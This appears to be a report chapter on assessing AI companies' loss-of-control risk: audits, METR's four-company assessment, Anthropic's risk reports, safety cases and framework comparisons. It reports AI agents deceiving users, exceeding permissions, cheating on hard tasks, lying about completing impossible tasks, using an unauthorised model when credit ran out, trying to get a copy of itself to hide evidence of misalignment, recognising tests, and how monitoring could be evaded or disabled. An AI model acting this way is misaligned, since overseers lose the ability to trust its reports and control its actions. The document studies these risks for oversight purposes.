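A fixed set of scenarios can reveal only the behaviour that its designers expected. Before a release, a developer or an outside evaluator may therefore carry out an alignment audit, a more open-ended search for misaligned behaviour. Auditors improvise situations, read the model's reasoning and follow up anything odd, and they may use other AI models to help. Because an audit is improvised and usually produces findings and a judgement, it is better than a benchmark for discovering new problems but worse for comparing two models.

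An audit also depends on what the developer lets the auditors see. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol concentrated on capability, but OpenAI also gave METR the model's unedited reasoning and told it about incidents inside the company. In some of these, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. It added that an ordinary test before release can't establish whether a model has merely become better at evading monitors, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

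Evidence from real use is harder to distort, because an agent doing a real job has less reason to suspect a test. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues incidents from real use, along with 18 from METR's own evaluations. In 25 incidents, the agent both exceeded its permissions and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

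That last finding offers limited reassurance, because an agent that had successfully erased its logs would be much less likely to appear in a catalogue. The catalogue also doesn't include the total number of tasks, so readers can't tell whether 25 cases is an alarming rate, as it would be in a thousand tasks, or a remarkably low one, as it would be in a billion. Companies could provide that number by publishing how many agent runs they monitored. Even so, METR gives this kind of evidence more weight than propensity benchmarks, which is reasonable while models can recognise so many tests.

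### Weak elicitation and training on the test

To guard against weak elicitation, METR first runs a new model on a few practice tasks to choose suitable scaffolding and fix failures unrelated to ability. Later it checks whether the model's token budget was large enough. The whole evaluation takes at least one or two weeks. OpenAI also gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably one without its usual safety restrictions, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do.

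A developer has little incentive to put more work into elicitation if a high score would place its model in a stricter tier, because the extra work can only make its position worse. When a score is low, an assessor should therefore ask how much effort went into elicitation and whether outsiders had the chance to get a higher one.

A propensity score can overstate how well a model behaves if its training included cases like the test. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of training older Claude models to behave well. Training a model on cases similar to a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test, but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Claude should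 follow, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped.

Two models with equally good scores on a test can behave differently elsewhere if one was trained on material similar to the test. To tell them apart, an assessor needs to know what was in the training data or use tests that the developer has never seen. Unseen tests are safer, because a developer could train on something similar to a published test without meaning to.

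### What a clean result proves

Suppose that an evaluator gives an agent 1,000 chances to resist a shutdown command and it never does. The true rate could still be above zero. If the agent resists with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

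(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

For 1,000 clean runs, this upper bound is 0.3%. If people then use the agent a million times in similar situations, it could resist up to 3,000 times. A company whose agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day would reach a million in ten days. To lower the bound to one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million clean runs. One failure in the first 1,000 would raise the bound from 0.3% to nearly 0.5%.

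The same rule applies to capability. The invented company that set its top threshold at one success in 20 attempts would need about 60 failures in a row to show with the same confidence that its agent was below the threshold. After only 30, the agent's true success rate could still be as high as one in ten.

The bound assumes that the runs are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose that the 1,000 runs consist of 25 scenarios with 40 runs each. If the agent does the same thing every time it meets a given scenario, the evaluator has really made only 25 observations, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 11%. Real agents fall somewhere in between. On METR's tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs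 per scenario and r is the correlation between them. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 gives

1,000 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.1) ≈ 204,

so the 1,000 runs are worth about 204 independent ones and the bound is 1.5%.

Averages can hide the same problem. If Gray Swan ran each of its 25 scenarios equally often, an overall cheating rate of 0.8% could mean 0.8% in every scenario, or 20% in one and none in the other 24. A model with the second pattern would be much more dangerous to a customer whose work resembled that one scenario. Failures may also happen close together in use, as they did when Vaid's agents copied one another. An operator that could manage 3,000 failures spread over a year might not be able to manage that many in one afternoon.

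The bound can fail if the tests don't represent real use. For example, an agent might resist shutdown only when it has a payment card and no human supervisor. If those conditions hold in 1% of real uses, and the agent resists in 20% of those, it would resist 2,000 times in a million uses. If none of the test scenarios included a payment card, the agent could pass three million runs, and the evaluator would report a rate below one in a million.

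Evaluation awareness has a similar effect. If the agent recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those, only 100 of the 1,000 runs are evidence of how it acts when it believes the situation is real. The bound is then 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million. The evaluator usually doesn't know which 100 runs those were, or whether there were any. If she can do another thousand runs, she would do better to use new situations taken from the agent's real work than to repeat the old ones.

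## Judging a company's models and safeguards together

Suppose a bank and a games studio use the same coding agent, which cheats in 1% of its tests. At the bank, the agent suggests changes and an engineer reads each one before running it. At the studio, the agent runs its own code overnight with all its user's permissions, and somebody looks through a sample of the logs once a week. The agent's test score is the same in both places, but the studio runs a much larger risk.

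Anthropic draws the same contrast in its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. It considers catastrophic sabotage very unlikely if models can't reliably carry out complex technical work and people closely review the models' output. It would consider such sabotage "highly plausible" if models did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. The likelihood would depend on whether the models had dangerous goals and how well people monitored them.

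Tests of a model measure its capability and propensity. Its affordances and the safeguards around it depend on the company, so an assessor has to examine the company too.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to judge companies' models and safeguards together. It covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public details it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

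METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a rogue deployment and how well it would survive attempts to find and shut it down. It grouped six key facts into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed despite the safeguards).

METR judged the agents' means, or capabilities, using six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. On one benchmark, MirrorCode, agents recreated complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Progress on this task is easy to check, and the work would take people weeks.

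They did much worse at strategy. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode about the findings, describes a set of 32 strategies for getting round Anthropic's monitoring, half of them effective. Anthropic's best internal models were little better than chance at telling which ones worked. A model that was hiding its ability would also score badly on such a test, but agents showed similar weaknesses where they had no obvious reason to hold back. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, was given $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as possible. In four runs it made nothing, so an agent like that would struggle to pay for its own servers.

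The evidence on motive came largely from cheating. Once METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Companies usually report much lower rates, which 80,000 Hours explains by saying that cheating becomes this common only when tasks are very hard or impossible. That explanation fits a result in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document published with the model, where the model lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples.

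Cheating matters here because agents usually have limited computing power, and more would help them finish their tasks. In one case, Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account it was given had no credit left. It noted that only its output would be scored, searched online for a model someone was offering for free, and used that instead. For an agent that behaves this way, completing a task could be reason enough to start unauthorised copies of itself, which would be a rogue deployment. But this behaviour doesn't show that the agent would resist attempts to shut them down.

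The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The companies' most capable models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so monitors can read that reasoning. METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the monitors by playing a malicious Claude. His work and a later METR exercise at OpenAI found that agents could in principle evade or disable monitoring. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked.

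Rein had an advantage over a real agent because nobody was monitoring his notes. METR believes that monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had read them. Rein himself expected a misaligned Claude to be caught within days, or weeks at most, because it would need many actions to achieve anything. Even a poor monitor can work this way. If it flags each suspicious action with a probability of only 10%, the chance that it flags at least one of 30 is

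1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

This assumes that the monitor's misses are independent. An agent that found one blind spot and stayed in it would last much longer.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. At Anthropic, for example, an agent might have taken only enough computing power unnoticed to run roughly one copy of a frontier model. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its conclusion is not a reason for confidence about the models of December.

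METR acknowledges several limits of the exercise. Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether another company joined and then withdrew because the findings looked bad. Companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which makes the report less useful to a regulator deciding which company needs stricter treatment. But the companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

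METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. In early December its home page didn't list a second report, but it didn't list the first one either. The page did list narrower studies of individual companies, including the one of OpenAI's monitoring.

### Anthropic's reports on its own models

A company can also write the assessment itself and ask outsiders to check it. Anthropic first did this in October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a pilot report as practice for obligations it might face later. The report dealt with sabotage, meaning misaligned autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model copying itself out of the company, poisoning the training data of future models, or doing safety research badly on purpose.

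In the pilot, Anthropic made three general claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across interactions. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but was less confident in some of the reasons for it. METR thought that Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests and act on misaligned goals without writing anything about either. It also complained that Anthropic had not explained how complex an attack on its training data would have to be to succeed, which depends on the company's own precautions. METR still considered the risk low, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were so limited, a reason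 that gets weaker with every new model.

The review's most useful tool was a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One assumption concerned training pressure on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide misbehaviour. Anthropic first replied that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that this might not be true, and revised parts of its report. The first answer could have been honest, but the mistake would probably have gone uncorrected if nobody outside the company had asked.

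After the February report, Anthropic published longer reports on more capable models, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) in April and the *Risk Report* (2026) in August.

| Date | Main models | Anthropic's estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
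| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low" in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic deserves credit for letting the estimate rise. But because the labels are not numbers, readers can't tell how much it rose.

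One of Anthropic's main arguments is that a new model is probably safe if it is similar in training and capability to an earlier model that has been widely used without showing signs of dangerous goals. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't use this argument to clear all its future models, because a series of small changes can add up to a large one.

The argument also depends on evidence from public use, which may not exist. When METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, it agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use that had already passed without a major incident. Nobody can gather that evidence for a model that stays inside the company. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, which is more capable than Mythos 5.

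In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. Models had already passed most of the relevant tests, so the conclusion rested mainly on the staff survey mentioned earlier, which had only 16 participants.

A developer knows more about its systems than any outside reviewer, and Anthropic has examined many more routes to harm than METR did in its four-company report. But the developer also chooses the evidence, some of which comes from its own models. To check whether training might encourage Opus 4.6 to seek power, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate each training environment from 0 to 100. No environment scored above 18, except for a few where the grader failed to run. This is a sensible way to screen a lot of material,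 but a blind spot shared by the two models could affect both the training and the check.

### How a safety case works

Anthropic's reports are close to safety cases. A safety case has four parts:

- The **claim** states what is safe, in which use and for how long.
- The **argument** explains why the claim follows from the evidence.
- The **evidence** consists of things like test results, drills and records of use.
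- The **defeaters** are conditions that would make the argument fail.

Companies often publish evidence without the other parts. Readers can't tell from a long list of test scores which score would have changed the company's conclusion. METR made a similar criticism of the pilot, asking Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical to its conclusion.

The simplest argument that a model poses little risk of loss of control is that it lacks the necessary capabilities. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* gives the example of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which relied mainly on the model's time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes. Such an argument for a leading model today has to depend much more on what the model tends to do and on the safeguards around it.

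In a short example case, an invented company claims that, for the next three months, its internal coding agent will not keep a rogue deployment running for more than 24 hours. The claim covers only writing and testing code on internal systems, without access to model weights.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent won't try | No attempts in 3,000 varied test runs, and six months' use of a similar model without an incident | Signs that the agent recognises the tests |
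| 2. If it tries, it has to write out its plan | It fails long tasks when it can't write out its reasoning | Training that penalises incriminating reasoning |
| 3. Monitors alert staff within 12 hours **(weakest step)** | They caught 190 of 200 planted violations | Agent activity that the monitors don't cover |
| 4. Staff stop every copy within another 12 hours | A shutdown drill took three hours | A new cloud provider that the drill didn't include |

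The claim holds if step 1 is true. The evidence for step 1 is arguably weaker than the evidence for step 3, because the agent may behave well only when it recognises a test. If step 1 is false, the claim can still hold, but only if steps 2, 3 and 4 are all true, so it fails if steps 1 and 3 are both false.

Step 3 looks well supported, since the monitors caught 95% of the planted violations. Now suppose that they cover only 90% of the agent's activity. If violations were spread evenly, the monitors would catch

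0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%

of them. An agent that knew which tenth of its activity was unmonitored could avoid them altogether. The planted violations also reflect only what the testers thought of. METR suggested testing monitors on models deliberately trained to misbehave, or on real incidents that people had found. The company could also stop the agent from working anywhere the monitors don't reach, which may be easier than building a better monitor.

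The 24-hour limit makes sense only for harm that staff can undo. They can delete an unauthorised copy on the company's own servers the next morning, but they can't retrieve model weights that have been sent outside the company. Anthropic treats reversible and irreversible threats separately in its August report for internal use. Irreversible threats need a safeguard that works before the harm occurs, such as the rule at Anthropic and OpenAI that two people must approve access to the weights. The invented claim therefore excludes agents with access to the weights.

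A safety case should also specify which later models it covers. In its pilot, Anthropic (2025) set conditions for covering later models and found that Opus 4.1 met them but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

Ajeya Cotra, who helped lead METR's four-company assessment, doubts that the field is ready to verify safety cases. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that investigators should concentrate on producing better evidence. She is probably right that a tidy argument can make a guess look settled, but writing out the steps also shows where evidence is missing. Without the table above, for example, the invented company might have spent another month testing step 1.

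### Assessing a company regularly or a model at release

Assessors have usually examined one model at the time of its public release. This way, they know exactly which model they are judging, and the company has a reason to answer their questions promptly if it can't launch until they finish.

But Anthropic uses its frontier models internally before releasing them. An assessment at release comes too late to cover that period, and may never happen for Model 2. It also misses later changes to permissions or monitoring when the model itself stays the same. For example, staff might give an old agent wider permissions, or turn off an alert that kept interrupting them.

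A regular assessment of the whole company can catch these changes, and METR considers it much more promising for risks from misalignment. Its main weakness is delay. METR's report came out on 19 May, about nine weeks after its assessment window closed. Anthropic publishes its reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and 80,000 Hours describes METR's method as suitable for use every six months.

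Suppose that each report appears two months after its window closes and the next one follows six months later. Just before the new report appears, the latest available evidence is eight months old. If the length of task that agents can handle doubles every seven months, as it did up to the end of 2025, agents will by then be handling tasks

2^(8/7) ≈ 2.2

times as long as those in the report. An assessment of the whole company can also hide differences within it, because good average monitoring doesn't help if one team runs its agents outside it.

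It is probably best to review the company regularly and do a shorter check whenever a more capable model enters internal use or one of the defeaters in the safety case occurs. The shorter check could focus on what has changed, because the regular review would already have covered things like access rules and shutdown drills.

### How independent the assessors are

METR has worked under several arrangements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a fairly light review of that section of the August report, based only on the company's internal version of the report. Later in the year, METR had much more access for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

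| METR's work | What METR could examine | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the 2025 pilot | Unredacted report, some internal documents, written answers and one staff interview | Review the text before publication; it made no changes |
| Four-company assessment | Internal models and non-public information | Leave silently or redact its own information, but not veto the public report |
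| Review of the August 2026 misalignment section | The internal report only | Veto or redact the review; it did neither |
| Study of AI research at Anthropic, October 2026 | Extensive internal data | Redact non-public information; it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

More access has not always given the public more evidence. METR learned far more from the October study than from the August review, but readers of the October study have to trust much of what it reports. METR at least had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Without that right, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete.

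METR also depends on the companies it assesses for model access and tokens, which it uses for other research as well. METR says that the need for good working relationships with them affected the design of its four-company assessment and some of its judgements. It can still reach unwelcome conclusions, as its criticism of Anthropic's February report shows, but a company can choose not to invite back an evaluator that annoys it and use another instead.

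Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge whether the evaluator did a good job. Companies could also learn from each other's safeguards, which competitors find hard to discuss privately. But publishing every detail would be unwise, because a full account of how to defeat a monitor could help an attacker and could end up in the training data of later models. METR suggested that Anthropic explore removing discussions of scheming strategies from that data.

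Evaluators could publish their methods, the share of agent activity that monitors cover and how many planted violations the monitors catch, while giving the details of each weakness only to the company and perhaps a regulator. That would let outsiders check most of the reasoning. Companies could still withdraw silently for as long as taking part is voluntary.

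## Drawing the tiers: how company frameworks use loss of control

Tiers exist to create an obligation to act on what reviewers find. If a reviewer discovers that a company's monitors miss a tenth of its agents' activity, that finding alone doesn't require anyone to respond. The companies that have drawn tiers disagree about what to measure, how many levels to have and what each level should require, so the same model can be treated quite differently depending on who built it.

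### What a tier measures

Caputo and colleagues prefer tiers based on estimated risk wherever experts can put numbers on probability and severity. A company can then compare safeguards on one scale, and a government can add up the risk across companies. They think this method suits cyberattacks because victims already report many of them. AI systems will also probably break into weak targets before strong ones, so small losses should give warning of large ones.

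This approach works poorly for loss of control because the severity is so hard to estimate. Small incidents now happen, but nobody knows how many to expect for each large one.

The memo therefore has a fallback order. For the software firm whose agent copied itself to rented servers, it might work like this:

- **Estimated risk.** A model enters the top tier if it has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a loss above $1 billion.
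- **Scenarios**, if nobody can estimate that. The top tier is for agents that could keep copies running outside the firm despite a serious effort to stop them. A lower tier is for agents whose copies staff could delete within a day.
- **Capability**, if scenarios don't work either. A model enters the top tier if it can rent a server, pay for it and install itself there unaided.

The capability rule is the easiest to apply but the least useful for predicting harm, because it puts a model that can copy itself but never would in the same tier as one that would do so at the first opportunity.

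Most companies start with a model's capabilities when they set tiers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". The levels for misalignment concern "instrumental reasoning", roughly a model's ability to work out intermediate steps, such as avoiding oversight, that would help it reach some other goal.

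Meta, which starts from failures of oversight, also gives cut-offs for propensity. Once a model reaches certain capabilities, Meta wants it to score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of agent misalignment. Meta calls these numbers illustrative and expects to revise them. They look lenient. If the misalignment score is the share of scenarios in which an agent misbehaves, a model could misbehave in half of them and still pass.

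Anthropic's policy also considers how people use a model. One of its thresholds covers systems that are "highly relied on", have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous work and subterfuge. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first to models used inside AI companies, because those models could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. The threshold reflects the actual risk better than one based on capability alone, since it includes what a model is in a position to do. But the policy doesn't define "highly relied on", so two honest assessors could disagree about when a company had reached the threshold.

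### How many tiers, and whether safeguards count

The Oxford memo sketches four tiers, from acceptable to unacceptable, and Meta has three: moderate or lower, high, and critical. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, draws a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for risk it considers intolerable. Developers can routinely deploy models below the yellow line, in the green zone, but should keep monitoring them. Models in the yellow zone, between the two lines, need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. In the red zone, developers should suspend deployment, development or both. In its first results, published in July 2025, the laboratory placed no models in the red zone but placed some reasoning models in the yellow zone for self-replication or deception.

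More tiers allow a more gradual response, but only if tests can distinguish between them. METR's standard method put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon between 5 and 40 hours. With tier boundaries at 5, 10, 20 and 40 hours, the model could have belonged in any of three tiers. A cautious company would choose the highest, so the two below it would have served no purpose. Current measurements can probably support no more than three broad levels, with the warning line well below the intolerable one.

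Companies also have to decide whether to rate a model before or after adding safeguards. Meta typically tests a version without them and assigns the tier on that basis. It then separately assesses the risk that remains with safeguards in place. In its risk reports, Anthropic considers the model's capabilities and the safeguards around it together to estimate an overall level of risk.

A rating before safeguards shows how bad things could get if the safeguards failed, and it doesn't change when staff switch off an alert. Used alone, though, it would give a company no credit for good monitoring. A rating after safeguards is a better guide to the danger people face today, but relying only on that rating could make a very dangerous model look ordinary because of one untested monitor.

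For loss of control, it isn't always clear what counts as a safeguard. If the software firm's agent has no payment card, that could be a precaution, which a rating before safeguards should ignore, or the agent's job may simply not require one. If it is a precaution, evaluators should test the agent with a card, which may well put the agent in a higher tier. It is safer to test the agent with every tool and permission that someone could plausibly grant it before the next assessment, and to publish its ratings both with and without safeguards.

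### The frameworks compared

The table is current as of early December 2026, except for two rows. The Google DeepMind row describes the 2025 version that Stelling and colleagues assessed, and the Shanghai row describes the laboratory's 2025 scheme. Anthropic's current version took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Framework | Loss-of-control threshold | Test | Required response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
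| Anthropic | Heavily used system with wide access that could plausibly carry out sabotage; separately, AI that could replace the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress | A written argument using evidence on capability, propensity and monitoring | Publish a risk report; for automated research, also log and analyse all critical development work | Anthropic, with outside review of reports |
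| OpenAI | Critical self-improvement: a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Capability tests, with alignment tests and monitoring alongside | Sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not a release is planned | Company leadership, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Instrumental reasoning, at two levels | Tests of stealth and of awareness of its situation | Monitoring of the model's reasoning at level 1; still a research question at level 2 | Internal review bodies |
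| Meta | Model could substantially contribute to a failure of evaluation or monitoring | Simple checkpoint tests, then harder and more realistic ones | Reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" before deployment (high) or further development (critical) | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yellow and red lines for self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research | Simulated scenarios | Stronger safeguards past the yellow line, suspension past the red one | The developer |

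In every row, the company that wants to use the model makes the decision. Meta's Chief AI Officer oversees the whole evaluation, supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, and approves deployment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. The bodies named in these frameworks also need staff to do the work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

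Thresholds for automated research show how differently companies can treat similar progress. Anthropic's main test is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, compared with both the rate the company would expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed significantly. The doubling applies to the growth rate, so if computing power and better algorithms together used to make training 9 times as effective in a year, doubling the pace would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the speedup.

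METR's October estimate that Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before is too imprecise to show whether the company had crossed this threshold. METR also used a different baseline from the policy's, so even a precise estimate might not have answered the question. Anthropic activated part of its policy in November, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news brief citing the *Financial Times*.

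OpenAI's Critical threshold would require a much larger change. If a new generation of model took ten months in 2024, it would have to take two, and the company would have to keep up that pace for several months. Meta instead looks at how quickly its models reach the top scores on new benchmarks, and suggests six months or less after release for at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields. Outsiders can check this more easily, but the result depends partly on how hard the benchmarks are. A company moving at twice its old pace could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold, fall far short of OpenAI's, and meet or miss Meta's depending on how hard other people had made the benchmarks.

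### OpenAI's rules of November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sorts models mainly by their stage of development: research, internal deployment or external deployment. During research, OpenAI contains models in sealed environments. When staff start using a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After release, OpenAI aims to prevent both misuse and misalignment at scale. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage.

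The research stage has the most specific rules. OpenAI trains its models without live internet access, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). It has its strongest models test the containment continually.

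A model that hides its abilities during a test may lower its capability rating, but this doesn't change which rules apply at a given stage, because the developer knows whether it is training the model or releasing it publicly. The research rules also apply before anyone knows how capable the model will be. But alignment tests still help decide whether the model moves to the next stage, so evaluation awareness could distort that decision.

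The 35-second limit is short enough to be useful, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face exchanged only about four messages or files in an average 35 seconds. But the 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, and staff may take hours to notice that they need to give it. The limit also covers output from OpenAI's own research jobs, so it doesn't protect against a copy running on someone else's computers.

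The stages add to the capability thresholds. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, may also define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework. An assessor told that an OpenAI model is below a threshold should therefore ask which document sets it.

### What companies have loosened and tightened

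The first version of Meta's framework counted a model as high or critical risk only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Under the April 2026 changes, it is generally enough for the model to "substantially contribute" to one, which should bring more models into the stricter tiers. Meta also added loss of control to the framework and promised to publish a report with each major release.

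But Meta's response to models in those tiers became less strict. For critical models, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and for high-risk models, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". A model still can't proceed until Meta has validated its safeguards, so the practical change may be modest, but the new wording makes continuing the normal outcome. Meta promises a justification whenever it changes the framework, yet its change log lists these changes without explaining why it dropped "Stop".

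Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic could deploy a model if the model's capabilities were far enough below the next threshold or if the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, announced in February, loosened the policy and separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do (Anthropic, 2026). The company will argue for the industry-wide measures but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasons that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

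That could happen, although Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't yet. But every leading company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them is bound. Anthropic tries to address this with commitments that apply when it can be confident that its relevant competitors are meeting the same standard. These commitments help only if companies can check on one another, which is difficult while so much of the evidence is private.

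The loosening was also less sudden than it looks. Stelling and colleagues found that the 2025 policies of Anthropic and OpenAI already let the companies consider competitors' practices. Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capability without those safeguards.

In exchange, Anthropic tightened its reporting rules, which now require it to publish risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and to grade itself publicly on those goals. One goal attached to its automated-research threshold was to outperform its bug bounty participants at finding weaknesses in its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal in October, almost three months early. However, the work tested filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, so it provides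 little evidence about whether Anthropic could control a misaligned model.

Companies can also be stricter than their policies require. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, Amodei (2026) wrote that control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. The pause is evidence that Anthropic is willing, but a company's leadership can reverse a voluntary decision.

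OpenAI mostly tightened its rules in the second half of 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and two pauses in training. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal and doesn't claim that its documents qualify yet.

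xAI made a less reassuring change. According to Stelling and colleagues, a draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the next month, left them out.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), with firm commitments scoring higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores.

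Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, 20 percentage points more than Anthropic.

Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. Meta did best with 22%. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI set a limit of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which covered weapons and cyberattacks but not loss of control. Google DeepMind explicitly set no limit for misalignment because it considered its levels for that risk exploratory.

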